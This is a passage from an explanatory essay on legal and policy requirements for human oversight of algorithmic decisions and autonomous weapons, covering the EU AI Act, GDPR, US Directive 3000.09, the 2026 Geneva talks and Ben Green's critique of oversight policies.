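Blaming the operator doesn't reduce anyone else's blame. An executive who sets a target of 1 per cent can foresee that staff will stop asking for extensions. The executive is responsible for that pressure, whether or not particular employees should have resisted it.

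### What European law asks of the person

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the most explicit legal requirements for the person who oversees a machine. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate.

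Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't mention the overseers' intentions, so a prejudiced overseer with skill and authority could satisfy it.

An employer who lets clerks override a program but disciplines those who do has arguably not given them authority. The Act doesn't expressly forbid targets like NaviHealth's, however, so regulators and courts would have to decide whether such targets breach Article 26. The requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias may also achieve little if employers only warn them about it, since warnings alone did not protect people in the experiments on training.

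These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and decisions on welfare benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act excludes military systems, so it doesn't protect the operator in the command post.

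Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these significantly affect them. In guidelines from 2018, European data-protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having someone approve whatever the program produces. Human review counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

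The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. The guidelines concentrate on what a reviewer is able to do, but under this judgment it also matters how much people actually rely on the score. A decision might still count as automated if a clerk has the power to overrule the score but almost never does.

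American regulators have set a narrower rule for Medicare Advantage. They told Ross and Herman that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a patient's stay, but can't end care based on the prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. This would rule out an automatic cut-off, but it doesn't directly prevent an insurer from setting a target that discourages the people who prepare the case from disagreeing with the prediction.

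### The American directive on weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

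The directive is more specific about training. Operators and commanders must have adequate training and doctrine so that they understand what a system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, and the armed forces must review that training and doctrine periodically. The controls must also give operators feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

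These rules deal with an operator's knowledge and equipment, but whether the operator may refuse an order depends on military law. Under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys it risks punishment. The inference doesn't apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

Military law therefore protects some moral objections much better than others. The law supports an operator who refuses to fire on men with their hands up, but one who refuses because two bystanders seem too many might be punished if a court accepts the commander's view that the strike was proportionate. A commander who wants to hear such objections has to tolerate some mistaken ones.

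### The Geneva talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use of lethal autonomous weapons complies with international law. States should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations and that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects. States should also limit the weapon's targets and where and how long it operates. They should train operators and commanders to understand their instructions and the weapon's capabilities and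 limitations, and take steps against automation bias. The draft adds that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

The draft doesn't address whether an operator may refuse to launch such a weapon, or what should happen to one who does. It also covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, so it excludes a targeting aid that recommends a strike which needs approval before it is carried out.

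The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said that the report kept a requirement of control and human judgement. In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text now aimed to ensure only that the weapons "can be understood". A weapon with a clear manual can be understood even if its operator has never opened the manual, but the ability claim requires that the operator actually understand it.

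States also disagree about what they accepted. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Russia wanted each state to decide for itself what form control should take. Austria regretted that the experts had deleted important paragraphs.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) on the July draft, the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on combatants who are surrendering. Under such a prohibition, the protection of people who surrender would not depend on an operator noticing them in time.

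Before the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. Instead, early on 21 November, the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. A News reports that the experts are due to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

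The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to A News. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Existing humanitarian law still applies, but how much training and authority operators get will depend mainly on their governments.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argues that the evidence shows people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He adds that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch the errors. By his account, lawmakers have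 in effect built moral crumple zones, since the agency and the developer can avoid responsibility when that person fails.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process. If the agency couldn't show that its staff would catch the algorithm's errors, it couldn't cite their presence as a reason to go ahead.

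If Green's claim is that people can never oversee a program, the workers in Allegheny County are a counterexample, because they often rejected wrong scores. Their decisions don't refute his proposal, since he wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence. But researchers obtained it only because of a technical fault, after the county had already started using the program.

Others reply that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several. A person might slow down a process that would otherwise be too fast, or treat those affected with dignity. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to explain their situation to a human, even if the human is no more accurate than the program. This reply is sound as long as the agency is honest about the person's role. If a clerk is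 there to listen, the agency shouldn't present the clerk as a safeguard against error.

Oversight can also take forms other than one person checking one output. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which specialists look for patterns across many cases and redesign the system, and compliance oversight, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Someone doing systemic oversight at NaviHealth could have compared the predictions with how patients fared after discharge, which no case manager had the time or data to do. Green might welcome this, because he too wants institutions to take on much of the burden that current policies place on individuals. But a systemic review can take weeks, which is too slow to save people who have just surrendered.

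An agency might need years to collect evidence on rare errors, but it could plant errors instead. Airport security software already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real bags and recording whether screeners notice them. An armed force could insert simulated surrenders into training exercises and measure how often operators refuse to strike. It could not score objections about proportionality this way, because there may be no agreed answer. Public approval is also harder to arrange for secret weapons, although a parliamentary committee with security clearance might stand in for the public.

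Green's test would be misleading if people took it in better conditions than they work in. Case managers who reject bad predictions in a trial, with plenty of time and no target, might accept the same predictions when they have 40 patients and an allowance of 1 per cent. An agency would therefore have to test its staff under the workload, deadlines and penalties they will face on the job, and retest them whenever managers change these.
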